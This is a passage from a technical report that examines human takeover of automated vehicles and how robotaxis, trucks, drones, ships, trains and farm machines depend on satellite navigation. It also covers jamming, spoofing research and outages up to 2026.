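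Whether people can use an override also depends on who is there. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft developed the same fault with a different crew, who switched off the motor and landed safely. A third pilot was in the cockpit and had no flying to do. That is one case, but it fits Bainbridge's view that people handle abnormal events better when they have fewer other tasks.

Boeing improved both the automation and the pilots' ability to override it. The revised software compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. Boeing also described the system to pilots, and regulators required new training. A car with an emergency steering wheel would need similar work. Its occupant would have to know that the automation had failed, ideally why it had failed, and that the wheel was now active. A button that stops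 the car is easier to use because stopping is a suitable response to most faults.

### Loss of skill through disuse

Cummings and Ryan note that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert recommending that pilots fly by hand more often. The alert is evidence that regulators were concerned about pilots losing manual skill, but it does not measure how much skill pilots had lost.

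In 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step of the route and recognising that an instrument had failed. If drivers are similar, a person who has not driven for years may still steer adequately but be slow to see what a situation requires.

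Drivers may differ from airline pilots, though, because pilots have thousands of hours of experience and regular tests, and motorists usually have neither. Bainbridge recorded a worry that early automated plants were relying on people who had learned their skills by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. Nearly all of today's owners of automated cars learned to drive in ordinary ones. Somebody who passes a driving test in 2035 and then lets the car do everything will be a much weaker backup.

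The obvious remedy is practice, and Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or training them in simulators. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She connected this with how much people value their skill and want to know that they could take over if they had to.

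On public roads, practice conflicts with the case for removing manual controls, because every practice mile puts other people at risk. Suppose that a car crashes four times as often under its owner as under its software, and the owner drives 5 percent of the miles to stay in practice. The overall crash rate is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15

or 15 percent higher than with the software alone. That may be worth paying if the owner's skill prevents enough crashes when the automation fails. With very reliable software it probably would not be. Simulator training avoids the risk, but Bainbridge warned that only a high-fidelity simulator can teach fast, accurate reactions, and that no simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

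### Urgent takeovers and stopped vehicles

Almost everything above concerns a person who takes over a moving vehicle. Most of the difficulty disappears if the car first stops by itself and the person then drives it away. Bainbridge made a similar distinction for industrial plants. She wrote that the machine should shut itself down automatically where shutting down is simple and cheap. Manual control suits processes that can wait several minutes while somebody works out what is happening, but failures that unfold within seconds need an automatic response. She ended the paper by observing that time pressure makes people, who are otherwise impressive problem solvers, less effective.

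Takeover times matter very little for a stationary car. If the occupant needs 25 seconds to put down a newspaper and find the pedals, the road stays blocked for 25 seconds longer. The Leeds steering results do not apply either, because they come from motorway speeds. At 6 km/h, the European limit for repositioning a stopped vehicle, a car covers 4.5 metres in 2.7 seconds and has about 1/300 of the kinetic energy it has at 30 metres a second. Half an hour of boredom before the stop does no harm as long as the person is alert afterwards.

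Some of the findings still apply. The person must understand the scene, and may need to work out how the car came to stop there and whether a cyclist is beside it. Loss of skill matters less at walking pace, but matters again once the driver joins fast traffic.

The experiments described here did not test people taking over a stopped car. Bainbridge's reasoning makes it likely that a competent adult, given time, could drive a stranded car to the side of the road, and so does everyday experience, since ordinary drivers pull away from a standstill many times a day. This would be too late to prevent whatever made the car stop.

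A takeover that could otherwise be slow can also become urgent because of where the car stops. On a level crossing with a train approaching, or in a tunnel filling with smoke, the occupants may have only a few seconds to decide whether to drive away or get out. On a level crossing, getting out is usually better because it doesn't require working controls or driving skill.

Trains and farm machines can normally stop, although a train needs a long distance. The crew of a drifting ship has time in open water but very little in a narrow channel. An aeroplane has to keep flying, but its pilots can gain time if they have drilled a response until they can do it without thinking. Bainbridge recommended this kind of training for failures that develop quickly but not instantly. For unreliable airspeed, the response is to set a pitch and thrust known to keep the aircraft flying, and only then to look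 for the cause.

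## How far automated vehicles depend on satellites

How long a vehicle can operate without satellite signals depends on what it uses them for. A robotaxi in a mapped city needs them mainly for a rough initial estimate of its position, while a self-steering tractor in a bare field has little else to steer by. Most vehicles fall between these two, and nearly all carry motion sensors that can track their position through a short loss of signal.

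### Inertial drift

An inertial unit contains accelerometers and gyroscopes. Software adds up the measured accelerations to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get distance travelled. The calculation uses no outside signal, so a jammer cannot interrupt it. But every accelerometer has a small error, called a bias, and adding up twice magnifies it:

position error = ½ × bias × time²

An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds, 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. A car that relied on this sensor alone would be a metre off after about 14 seconds, enough to leave its lane. Because the error grows with the square of time, a sensor with a hundredth of the bias stays within the same limit for only ten times as long.

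Wheel sensors slow the drift because they measure distance directly. A 1 percent error in measured distance makes the estimated position wrong by 10 metres after a kilometre, whether the trip took one minute or ten, and the error stops growing when the car stops. A heading error of half a degree also puts the estimate about 9 metres to one side after a kilometre. The car can remove the accumulated error each time it matches its surroundings to a map, so the inertial unit only has to cover the interval until the next match. Over two seconds, the accelerometer in the example adds an error of 2 centimetres.

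### How a robotaxi finds its place on a map

A robotaxi can match laser, camera or radar data to a stored map as follows:

1. Before service begins, staff drive sensor-equipped cars down each street. Waymo (2020) describes how its laser scanners (lidar) record the surroundings in three dimensions, and how the company turns the recordings into a map with lane lines, traffic signals and speed limits.
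2. The robotaxi starts with a rough position, from GPS or from where it last parked. Robohub, a robotics website, explains that GPS narrows the part of the map the car has to search.
3. The software picks out fixed features from the live scan, such as kerbs, poles and the corners of buildings.
4. It matches those features to the ones on the map.
5. It calculates the position and heading at which the scan fits the map best.
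6. Inertial and wheel sensors carry that position forward until the next match.

Suppose the map places a lamp post 250 metres east and 80 metres north of a reference point. If the laser detects the post 20 metres east and 5 metres north of the car, the car must be 230 metres east and 75 metres north of that point. One post is enough only if the car's heading is already known. A second post gives the heading, and the car can use further features to average out small errors.

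Step 4 is risky because the software can mistake one lamp post for another. Inside GNSS points out that lamp posts, unlike satellites, don't identify themselves with a unique code. If the posts stand 30 metres apart, mistaking one for the next puts the car's calculated position off by 30 metres. A satellite fix accurate to a few metres would expose that mistake, so even a car that can drive without satellites loses a useful check when the signals disappear.

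Map matching can work indefinitely as long as the street still resembles the map. Heavy rain, fog and an out-of-date map make laser matching worse. Radar works better in bad weather but gives a coarser picture, and cameras can match painted markings and signs when these are visible.

### What the robotaxi companies claim

Waymo states that its cars match detailed maps with live sensor data "instead of relying solely on external data such as GPS". The word "solely" leaves open how much the cars use GPS, but Waymo also claims that its maps let them navigate in tunnels and between skyscrapers, where GPS works badly. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, likewise writes that the cars continuously compare sensor readings with stored maps. The cars also carry two inertial systems that cross-check each other, and either can take over if the other fails.

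The Chinese company Baidu combines GPS, inertial sensors and laser-to-map matching in its Apollo driving system. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) reports that Baidu tested this combination with a large fleet in city centres, on motorways and in tunnels, and achieved an accuracy of 5.4 centimetres.

Tesla's cars rely mainly on cameras. Most of the warnings in *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, part of the Model 3 manual, concern poor visibility, dirty cameras and unclear road markings. The list for Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, does not mention loss of GPS. Other functions do depend on GPS. Cruise control may slow the car unnecessarily near an exit because of GPS limitations, and a feature that speeds up for overtaking may cancel without GPS data. Tessie's *APS_w136_gpsDisabled*, a third-party copy of a Tesla fault alert, also warns that some Autopilot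 features may stop working when the GPS receiver has a problem. The manual covers a car with a supervising driver, so it is only indirect evidence about Tesla's robotaxis.

The 2026 war with Iran tested these claims in practice, as GPS receivers in the United Arab Emirates and several neighbouring countries showed false positions for weeks. During this disruption, on 13 March, Autogo began commercial robotaxi operations on Yas Island in Abu Dhabi. Its parent company, K2, claimed in The National's *How Abu Dhabi's autonomous taxis navigate GPS glitches to ensure safe travels* (2026) that the cars compare GPS with cameras and lidar, discard false signals and keep driving. A reporter took a ride during which the safety officer never touched the wheel. This evidence is encouraging, but it consists of a company's claim and one journey with a safety officer who could have taken over.

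Another operator, WeRide, suspended its Dubai fleet early that month but kept its cars running in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, according to Reuters' *WeRide suspends robotaxi fleet in Dubai as Iran conflict widens* (2026). Reuters linked the suspension to the conflict in general and did not mention GPS. On 31 March, WeRide (2026) announced paid rides in Dubai with no operator on board. It probably would not have done this unless its cars could drive through GPS interference, but it released no test results.

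Some people in the navigation industry think cars are more dependent than this. RNTF's *ESA study* (2026), a post by a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, argues that without "PNT" (positioning, navigation and timing) "unmanned systems aren't going anywhere". That is true if PNT includes maps and lasers, but it doesn't mean that every such vehicle needs satellites. The European Space Agency study that the post summarises found that automated driving needs positioning that is available, robust and verifiable as well as accurate, and that the largest gap was making such positioning affordable beyond pilot projects. A robotaxi company can pay for lidar and a map of one city more easily than the maker of a cheap family car can pay for lidar and maps of everywhere the car might go.

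### False signals and combined sensors

Early demonstrations of spoofing involved cars that used satellites mostly to follow a route. In 2019 the Israeli security company Regulus Cyber sent false satellite signals to a Tesla Model 3 that was driving itself along a motorway under supervision. Carrier Management (2019) reported the company's claim that the car was three miles from its exit but slowed abruptly, as if the exit were 500 feet away. Ars Technica, quoted in RNTF's *Spoofing a Tesla*, judged the hack plausible but its implications "wildly overstated". The false signals caused an error about where to turn, which is dangerous at speed, but they did not give Regulus control of the steering.

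A robotaxi is harder to mislead because its software weighs several sources against one another. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its motion and then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new measurement. In one dimension:

new position = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction, and R is the variance of the measurement. The less certain the prediction, the closer K is to 1 and the more the filter follows the measurement. To keep out wild readings, the software also applies a test. In a common version it rejects a measurement if

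(measurement − prediction)² / (P + R) > 3.841

Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 5 centimetres and the satellite fix has one of 10 centimetres. K is then 0.2, and the filter rejects any fix more than about 22 centimetres from the prediction. A false fix 30 centimetres to one side has no effect. But if the prediction's typical error grows to 20 centimetres, K rises to 0.8 and the limit rises to about 44 centimetres. The same false fix now passes the test and moves the car's estimated position by 24 centimetres.

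Shen and colleagues found this kind of weakness in Baidu's software in 2020. They calculated the largest position error that false signals could cause in recorded drives, and in 71 percent of cases it was less than 50 centimetres. The error would have to exceed 90 centimetres to take the car off the road and reach 2.4 metres to put it in the opposite lane. In a few cases, though, it passed 2 metres because the filter relied on the false satellite position and rejected the other sensors' readings. When the researchers designed a two-minute attack to exploit those moments, it succeeded in at least 97 percent of attempts to force the car off the road and 91.3 percent of attempts to put it in the opposite lane. Those rates were achieved with the best settings for each recording. With settings chosen in advance, they were 84.2 and 80.7 percent.

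In the designs that Shen and colleagues studied, cameras and lasers looked for obstacles, and the software relied on the estimated position to keep the car on the road. A wrong estimate might therefore have caused a crash even if those sensors worked perfectly. A system that also checks directly for the kerb and lane lines should be harder to mislead.

The experiment used six recordings and no moving car, and the Baidu software is now at least six years old. The attack also assumed that the attacker could follow one victim closely, so the result is a serious warning about individual cars but weak evidence that someone could send a whole fleet off the road. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, concludes that combining sensors reduces the effect of false satellite signals in practice, and that attackers can often control the false position only to within metres. The review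 also describes how some cars use satellite data to correct laser scans for the car's own motion, so a false signal can affect what the laser scanner appears to detect.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on detecting false positions that change gradually. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare the distance calculated from satellite data with the distance measured by the car's own sensors, and track how the difference changes. In one of their datasets, the method detected both attacks within four measurements of the start. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) addresses the same problem using recorded Honda driving data, and *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) adds positions estimated from communication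 networks.

A skilled attacker might keep the false route consistent with both the car's movement and the road layout. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) therefore adds a check that the manoeuvre implied by the satellite position agrees with the camera images. If the satellites indicate a left turn while the camera shows the car going straight on, one of them is wrong. The paper reports a test of this method on altered data. None of these defences has yet had a published trial across a working robotaxi fleet. A method that detects most attacks could still cause trouble if it often raised false alarms.

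Using several satellite systems helps against an attacker who imitates only some of them. During Jammertest 2024, a field trial in Norway, the organisers' false signals did not imitate GLONASS or BeiDou. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) could therefore use those two systems to establish the true position. A jammer that covers all the frequencies removes this protection.

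### Trucks

Driverless trucks on public roads can use the same method as robotaxis. Aurora, which began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, makes detailed maps of its routes. A motorway has fewer distinctive features than a city street, but a truck can still use lane lines and barriers to find its position from side to side. Its position along the road is less certain but usually matters less, because a truck five metres ahead of its calculated position is still in its lane. The error matters near an exit or a lane closure.

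Trucks in open-pit mines depend on satellites much more. Every blast and load changes the shape of the pit, so a stored map soon goes out of date. The trucks use high-precision GNSS to follow set routes and normally stop if they lose it. Stopping on a private mine road costs money but endangers few people.

### Delivery drones

A small drone uses GNSS to follow its route, hold its position in wind and find the delivery point. Its light, cheap inertial unit can keep it level without satellites but can't hold it in place. In a wind of 8 metres per second, a drone that only keeps itself level could drift nearly 500 metres in a minute.

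Cameras are a drone's main replacement for satellite navigation. Software measures how the ground appears to move beneath the drone, or compares the view with stored aerial pictures, and a printed marker can guide the landing. This can work in good light over a varied landscape until the battery runs down, often less than an hour after take-off. It works badly over water, in the dark and in fog. A drone without suitable cameras has to land almost at once, perhaps on a road.

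### Airliners

An airliner's autopilot flies most of the route, usually with GNSS as one of its sources of position. GNSS also guides approaches to many airports and supplies position data to air traffic controllers and to the system that warns pilots of high ground.

Large airliners carry two or three inertial units far better than those in cars. Their position error typically grows by no more than about two nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) an hour, which is tolerable over an ocean, where controllers keep aircraft well apart. Over land, radio beacons correct the drift. Most large airports have a radio landing system that guides aircraft to the runway without satellites. A smaller airport may have only a satellite approach, so if satellite navigation were lost in low cloud, the crew would have to divert.

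False signals can cause more difficulty than lost ones. A terrain warning system that receives a false position over mountains may warn pilots to climb when they are above the sea. Michigan Public (2024) reported that spoofing traced to Israel, intended to deter missiles, was forcing pilots and ship captains to abandon automated safety systems. Switching those systems off let crews keep flying and sailing normally, but it also removed protection they might need later in the journey. An aircraft without a pilot would need software that could judge when to switch them off.

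### Crewless ships

Ships use GNSS for the autopilot, the electronic chart and the position they broadcast to other vessels. Without GNSS, a ship near land can compare its radar picture with the charted coastline, much as a robotaxi uses its map. Far from land, it has to estimate its position from a compass and a speed sensor. An unmeasured current of one knot would put that estimate off by 1.85 kilometres after an hour. In mid-ocean, the error may not matter for many hours. In a channel with 100 metres of room on each side, the same current could put the ship aground in just over three minutes if radar and cameras did not correct the error.

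Satellite internet terminals often use GNSS to work out where to point their beams. A crewless ship that loses GNSS might therefore also lose its link to the control centre when it needs help with navigation.

An experiment at sea shows that a crew does not always help when GPS signals are false. In June 2013, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin and his students tested false signals on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. No alarm sounded. The chart display showed the yacht drifting off course, and the crew, who had full control of the steering, corrected for the apparent drift. Their corrections moved the yacht onto a parallel track hundreds of metres from the intended one. A radar fix on a nearby coast would have revealed the error, but the yacht was in open water.

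### Trains

Rails steer a train, so its control system only has to determine which track it is on and how far along. On most main lines of the American freight railways, a safety system called positive train control locates the train using GPS, wheel sensors and a track database. A driver still runs the train, and the system brakes if it is about to pass a stop signal or exceed a speed limit. Without GPS, the wheel sensors can keep track of the train's position for some distance. If the system can no longer locate the train reliably, it stops protecting the train, and the crew continues under rules that usually require lower speeds, so the main effect would be delay.

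Europe's standard train control system uses beacons fixed between the rails. A passing train powers each beacon by radio, and the beacon sends back its identity and location. Wheel sensors then measure the distance travelled from that beacon. The standard allows an error of 5 metres plus 5 percent of that distance, so the system can locate a train one kilometre past a beacon to within 55 metres, and the error disappears at the next beacon. Driverless metros also use equipment along the track, since many run in tunnels that satellite signals cannot reach.

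### Self-steering farm machines

Farmers use GNSS with corrections from a fixed receiver nearby to steer tractors to within two or three centimetres. That precision lets a farmer plant, spray and harvest along the same lines without crushing the crop or leaving gaps. The corrections arrive by radio or mobile phone. If they stop but the satellite signals continue, some receivers can keep close to full accuracy for up to about 20 minutes.

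If the satellite signals themselves fail, the position error of an inertial unit working alone, with a bias of 0.01 m/s², exceeds a limit of 3 centimetres after about two and a half seconds. Wheel sensors help less than on a road because tractor wheels slip in soft soil. Cameras or mechanical feelers can follow a crop that has already come up, but a freshly ploughed field has no rows to follow.

Even a weak signal disturbance can stop work, as happened to many tractors in the solar storm of May 2024. Phonandroid's *Une tempête solaire pourrait provoquer des accidents de voitures autonomes* reports a warning, from a study of a solar storm in November 2025, that errors of just 1 to 2 metres could be catastrophic for precision farming and autonomous vehicles. The warning is reasonable for a planter that works to within a few centimetres, but too broad for a robotaxi that finds its lane with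 a laser and a map. If a tractor has a driver, the driver can carry on by hand, though less accurately, but a driverless tractor has to stop.

### The hidden dependence on satellite time

A car that needs no satellite position may still need a mobile network that runs on satellite time. In many 5G networks, where masts send and receive in turns on the same frequency, each mast must stay within about 1.5 microseconds of a common time. After the satellite signal disappears, holdover lasts until the mast's own clock has drifted beyond that limit:

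time error = clock's rate error × time since the signal was lost

A clock whose rate is wrong by one part in ten billion will be off by 1.5 microseconds after 15,000 seconds, or about four hours. Holdover therefore depends mostly on the quality of the clock. The periods below are typical, but an old clock or a change in temperature can shorten them considerably.

| Clock | Typical holdover at 1.5 microseconds |
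|---|---|
| Basic temperature-compensated quartz | Minutes |
| Quartz in a heated enclosure | A few hours to a day |
| Rubidium atomic clock | One to several days |
| Caesium atomic clock | Weeks or longer |

When holdover runs out, equipment often stops transmitting to avoid interfering with neighbouring masts. Networks that send and receive on separate frequencies need less exact timing and can keep running much longer. Some operators also distribute time by cable from a few central clocks, so a jammer beside one mast may have no effect on its timing.

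False signals can shift a clock without starting holdover, because the receiver still appears to work. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) recorded false signals at Jammertest changing both the time and the location a receiver reported.

An hour of jamming should therefore leave a well-equipped network running, but an outage of several days could disable many masts. Without them, a robotaxi could still follow its map, but it would lose remote assistance, bookings and orders to avoid a closed area. Under German law it would have to stop. An attacker can also jam the phone network directly, with immediate effect. InsideEVs' *Tesla Wants To Know What Happens If Someone Messes With Its Robotaxis* describes a Tesla application to test its vehicles indoors against such interference.

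Data centres also use satellite time, mainly to keep transactions and log entries in order. Many of their systems can tolerate errors of about a millisecond, several hundred times what a 5G mast can tolerate. A clock with the same error of one part in ten billion would take almost four months to drift that far. A vehicle's mobile link is therefore likely to fail long before the data centre behind it.

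Vehicle-to-vehicle messages depend on satellites for time and position. Equipped cars broadcast their location and speed several times a second, and many of the radios use GNSS to coordinate their transmissions. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) examines an attack that introduces position errors into such a radio without an abrupt loss of signal. A car could then broadcast a false position to every vehicle nearby, including those whose own receivers are working normally. The danger is small if the other cars are designed, as the International Transport Forum advises, never to rely on such shared channels alone to avoid a crash.

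### Dependence by vehicle type

The table ranks types of automated vehicle from most to least dependent on satellites, by how soon a loss of GNSS would stop or seriously restrict the automation, assuming the mobile network still works. The order is approximate because equipment varies within each type.

| Vehicle | Main use of GNSS | What replaces it | How long the replacement lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
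| Self-steering farm machines | Steering to a few centimetres | Inertial unit; cameras or feelers where a crop is visible | Seconds on bare soil; longer along visible rows |
| Delivery drones | Route, hovering and landing | Cameras and inertial unit | Seconds without cameras; up to the rest of the flight with them |
| Driverless mine trucks | Following set routes | Wheel and inertial sensors | Usually just long enough to stop |
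| Crewless ships | Course, chart and broadcast position | Radar near land; compass and speed sensor at sea | Minutes in a channel without radar; hours in open water |
| American trains with GPS-based control | Locating the train for automatic braking | Wheel sensors and track database, then slower running by the crew | A limited distance with protection |
| Airliners | Cruise position, some approaches and terrain warnings | Inertial units, radio beacons and landing systems | Hours in cruise; no fixed limit within range of beacons |
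| Driverless trucks on mapped roads | Rough position and a check on map matching | Laser, camera or radar matched to a map | No fixed limit while the map matches the road |
| Robotaxis in mapped cities | Rough position and a check on map matching | Laser, camera or radar matched to a map | No fixed limit while the map matches the street |
| European trains with trackside beacons, and driverless metros | Little or none for train control | Beacons and wheel sensors | As long as the trackside equipment works |

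## What can disrupt satellite navigation, how widely and for how long

A robotaxi can manage without satellite signals for ten seconds by using its motion sensors, and a mobile network with good clocks can manage for a day. Whether that is long enough depends on what cut off the signals. A faulty camera can block GPS in one street, a military jammer can block it along a whole coast, and a solar storm can block it across half the Earth. The causes that affect the largest areas are also the rarest. Armed forces now jam satellite signals somewhere every day, but nobody has yet shot down a navigation satellite.

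### Regional interference

Small disturbances are often accidental. EEJournal's *What Happens When Your GPS Fails?* (2011), a summary of a Royal Academy of Engineering report, mentions a badly installed security camera that blocked GPS within a kilometre. The authorities can find such a source and switch it off.

Military jamming is harder to stop. Armies use it to keep drones and missiles from finding their targets, and civilian ships, aircraft and cars nearby lose the same signals. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN body that allocates radio frequencies, helps states resolve interference, but its rules exclude military uses, as Gaur explains in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*.

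#### The Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz

The largest case on record began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Within 24 hours, navigation systems on ships in the Gulf showed the ships at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian soil (Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). Windward, an Israeli company that tracks shipping, counted more than 1,100 affected ships that day. Lloyd's List Intelligence, a competitor, logged 1,735 incidents on 655 ships by 3 March. A typical incident lasted three to four hours.

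The region had also seen heavy interference during the shorter war of June 2025, when Windward counted about 1,600 affected vessels, including small craft. The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that, at the peak, nearly a quarter of all vessels in the area had their GPS disrupted at least once in 24 hours.

The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) says Iran is mainly responsible for the interference in the Middle East. Todd Humphreys, who ran the 2013 yacht experiment, thinks both sides are probably responsible. He suggests in the UT Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* that Gulf states may be directing interference at their own coasts to throw Iranian drones off course, and accepting the disruption to their own traffic.

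Interference in the Gulf continued during the formal ceasefire between the United States and Iran, which UKMTO (2026), the British naval office that advises merchant ships, dates from 8 April to 8 July. In June, jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz, an expert from the British research centre Satellite Applications Catapult told a parliamentary hearing covered by The National. Lhomedet and Terroy, in *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit*, quote the head of Fugro, a Dutch seabed survey company, as saying in November that jamming sometimes prevented his ships in the Gulf from working. A ship usually gets its position back within hours, but the Gulf as a whole has had interference for more than eight months.

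Worldwide totals are harder to trust. Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* gives about 978,000 incidents for the first quarter of 2026, or nearly 11,000 a day, with 98 percent of them in and around the Gulf. PortNews, a shipping news site, reports that Windward's later averages were 5,087 a day in the second quarter, 5,131 in the third and 5,360 in September. If Windward counted incidents the same way throughout, interference fell by about half after the first quarter and then levelled off.

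Windward seems to have changed how it counts ships, however. It put the number of affected vessels at about 6,700 for the last quarter of 2025 and 124,235 for the third quarter of 2026. The second figure is larger than the world's merchant fleet, so it probably includes many small craft. The National repeated the 98 percent share in November, but it matches Windward's first-quarter figure and may be out of date.

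Jamming also corrupts the data that analysts use to measure its effects, because ships broadcast their GPS positions to one another and to tracking companies. PortNews' *Windward flags 1.24m false ship-to-ship meetings in bunker compliance warning* reports Windward's finding that 393 of the 642 passages through the Strait of Hormuz logged in August never took place. Traffic that the company measured independently was only 1.2 percent lower during jamming than in quiet periods. The crews of the ships that did sail could use radar, charts and the view from the bridge.

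#### The Baltic and the view from orbit

Interference around the Baltic is less concentrated but has become routine. Inside GNSS reports that cases involving aircraft in Poland rose from 1,908 in October 2024 to 2,732 in January 2025, and that Sweden's transport authorities described the interference as "almost daily". *Ground-Based GPS Jamming Now Reaches Satellites* (Sensors and Systems, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Latvia's communications regulator attributed the interference to three permanent Russian sites, in Kaliningrad and the Leningrad and Pskov regions.

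The best evidence for 2026 comes from satellites in low orbits, which use GNSS to find their own position. Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark used public data from the European Union's Sentinel satellites to map where these receivers had trouble. Their map, SAT-JAM, covers a rolling period of about 40 days. RNTF's *Jamming that even satellites can hear ('deaf zones' over Europe & Asia)* (2026) describes the underlying paper, which covers five years. Transmitters around the war in Ukraine interfered with receivers in orbit over a region thousands of kilometres across, and the problem has grown since 2024.

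A second set of measurements comes from a test satellite owned by Xona, which is building an alternative to GPS and so benefits from bad news about it (*'It's quite a bit more than we expected'*, Space.com). Attack of the Fanboy's *A Space Force-adjacent navigation startup just proved satellites aren't safe* reports disruption along a corridor from France to Pakistan and clean reception over North America.

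These maps exaggerate what a car would experience. The signals travel in nearly straight lines, so a receiver picks up a jammer only if nothing stands between them. On a smooth Earth, the distance to the horizon is about

d = √(2Rh)

where R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres) and h is the receiver's height. For a car aerial two metres up, the horizon is 5 kilometres away. For an airliner at 11 kilometres it is about 370 kilometres away, and for a satellite at 700 kilometres about 3,000. A jammer on a mast reaches further along the ground, but hills and buildings block much of it. GPSJAM, a website that maps interference from aircraft reports, gives the same explanation to people in its red zones whose phones work normally. The map also cannot identify the transmitter or show whether the interference is deliberate, as 24tv.ua's *Неожиданная жертва* notes of SAT-JAM.

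A nearby transmitter gets around this protection, which is why cars in the Emirates showed false positions for weeks in March 2026. The transmitter need not belong to an enemy. Late on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported losing GPS. One large container ship's data briefly showed a speed of over 100 knots. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, found that the disturbance lasted about an hour and covered more than 100 miles. The local harbour safety committee recorded a GPS test as the likely cause. The weather was clear and every ship reached port.

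Regional interference is already happening, so there is no need to estimate its probability. But a vehicle company does not know whether the interference will reach the city where the company operates.

#### Bursts from Russian satellites

The horizon does very little to limit the reach of a jammer in space. In *Chasing Lightning*, Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026) searched seven years of records from 165 ground stations and found 75 days on which reception dropped at the same moment across Europe, Greenland and Canada. On one day in June 2021, 58 stations recorded the same burst, including some in Finland, Italy and Greenland. No single transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft could have reached all of them.

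On 11 February 2026, receivers in Amsterdam and Trondheim recorded 2.3 seconds of the same burst of interference. It reached them at slightly different times, and the difference depends on the transmitter's position. Of the satellites above the horizon for every affected station, only Cosmos 2546 fitted the measurements. It belongs to Russia's system for detecting missile launches, and at least one satellite of that system was high in the sky on all 75 days. Most bursts fell within working hours on weekdays, which suggests that people triggered them.

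Each burst lasted less than ten seconds, and the largest drop in the signal-to-noise ratio was 10 decibels, to a tenth of its normal level. UT Radionavigation Lab's *Russian Satellites Caught Jamming GPS in Europe* (2026) states that the bursts caused no major disruption. Even if a car's receiver lost its position for five seconds, the inertial unit described earlier would be off by about 12 centimetres.

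The bursts matter because a longer or stronger one could be more disruptive. RNTF's *Russian Satellites Have Been Jamming GPS Signals Across Europe, Scientists Say* (2026) concludes that Russia could have jammed GPS across northern Europe or the United States, which is more than the evidence shows. Nobody outside Russia knows how long these satellites could keep transmitting or at what power, and Ars Technica's *Tests suggest Russian satellites can jam GPS on a continental scale* (2026) reports that it is still uncertain whether the interference was intentional.

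### Faults inside one system

Navigation satellites depend on ground systems to calculate their orbits. Ground stations track the satellites, computers predict where each one will be and how far its clock will have drifted, and the operator uploads these predictions for the satellites to broadcast. One mistake on the ground can therefore affect a whole constellation and its users worldwide.

GLONASS had the worst such failure. In the early hours of 2 April 2014, Moscow time, its satellites began broadcasting orbital data that misstated their positions by up to about 200 kilometres. The fault lasted around 11 hours because Russian controllers could correct a satellite only when it was within range of their ground stations. For users this was more like spoofing than jamming, since the signals were strong and appeared valid. A receiver that also used GPS could detect the mismatch if its software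 compared the two systems.

A subtler GPS fault occurred in January 2016, when the US Air Force retired its oldest GPS satellite and triggered an error in the ground software. Fifteen of the remaining satellites then broadcast a faulty correction for converting GPS time into Coordinated Universal Time, the standard for civil clocks. Equipment that applied the correction was wrong by 13.7 microseconds, about nine times the error a 5G mast can tolerate. The problem lasted about half a day and set off alarms in telecommunications networks.

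Vehicles could still determine their positions, because a receiver calculates position from GPS time and does not need the conversion. If an error of the same size had affected the timing of one satellite's ranging signal, the measured distance to that satellite would have been wrong by about 4.1 kilometres.

Galileo's outage in July 2019 lasted the longest. Equipment failed in the control centres that calculate time and orbit predictions, so the satellites had no updated predictions to broadcast. The signals continued, but from 11 July the operator warned users not to rely on them, and service returned about six days later. Most people noticed nothing, because Galileo was still in its initial phase and nearly every receiver that used it also used GPS.

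That makes three failures affecting most or all of a constellation between 2014 and 2026, or roughly one every four years. This rate is crude, because it leaves out smaller faults and operators have changed their software since. But it suggests that somebody who buys an automated tractor today will probably see another such failure during the machine's working life.

### Solar storms

A solar flare sometimes releases a burst of radio noise that reaches the Earth in just over eight minutes and drowns out satellite navigation signals on the whole sunlit side. Clements and colleagues describe a burst on 11 November 2025. At a station in South Africa, reception on two of the GPS frequencies fell by as much as 17 decibels, to about a fiftieth of normal, for hundreds of seconds. They cite earlier research on bursts in the 2000s, when the fall reached 25 decibels. The bursts usually end within an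 hour and do no damage.

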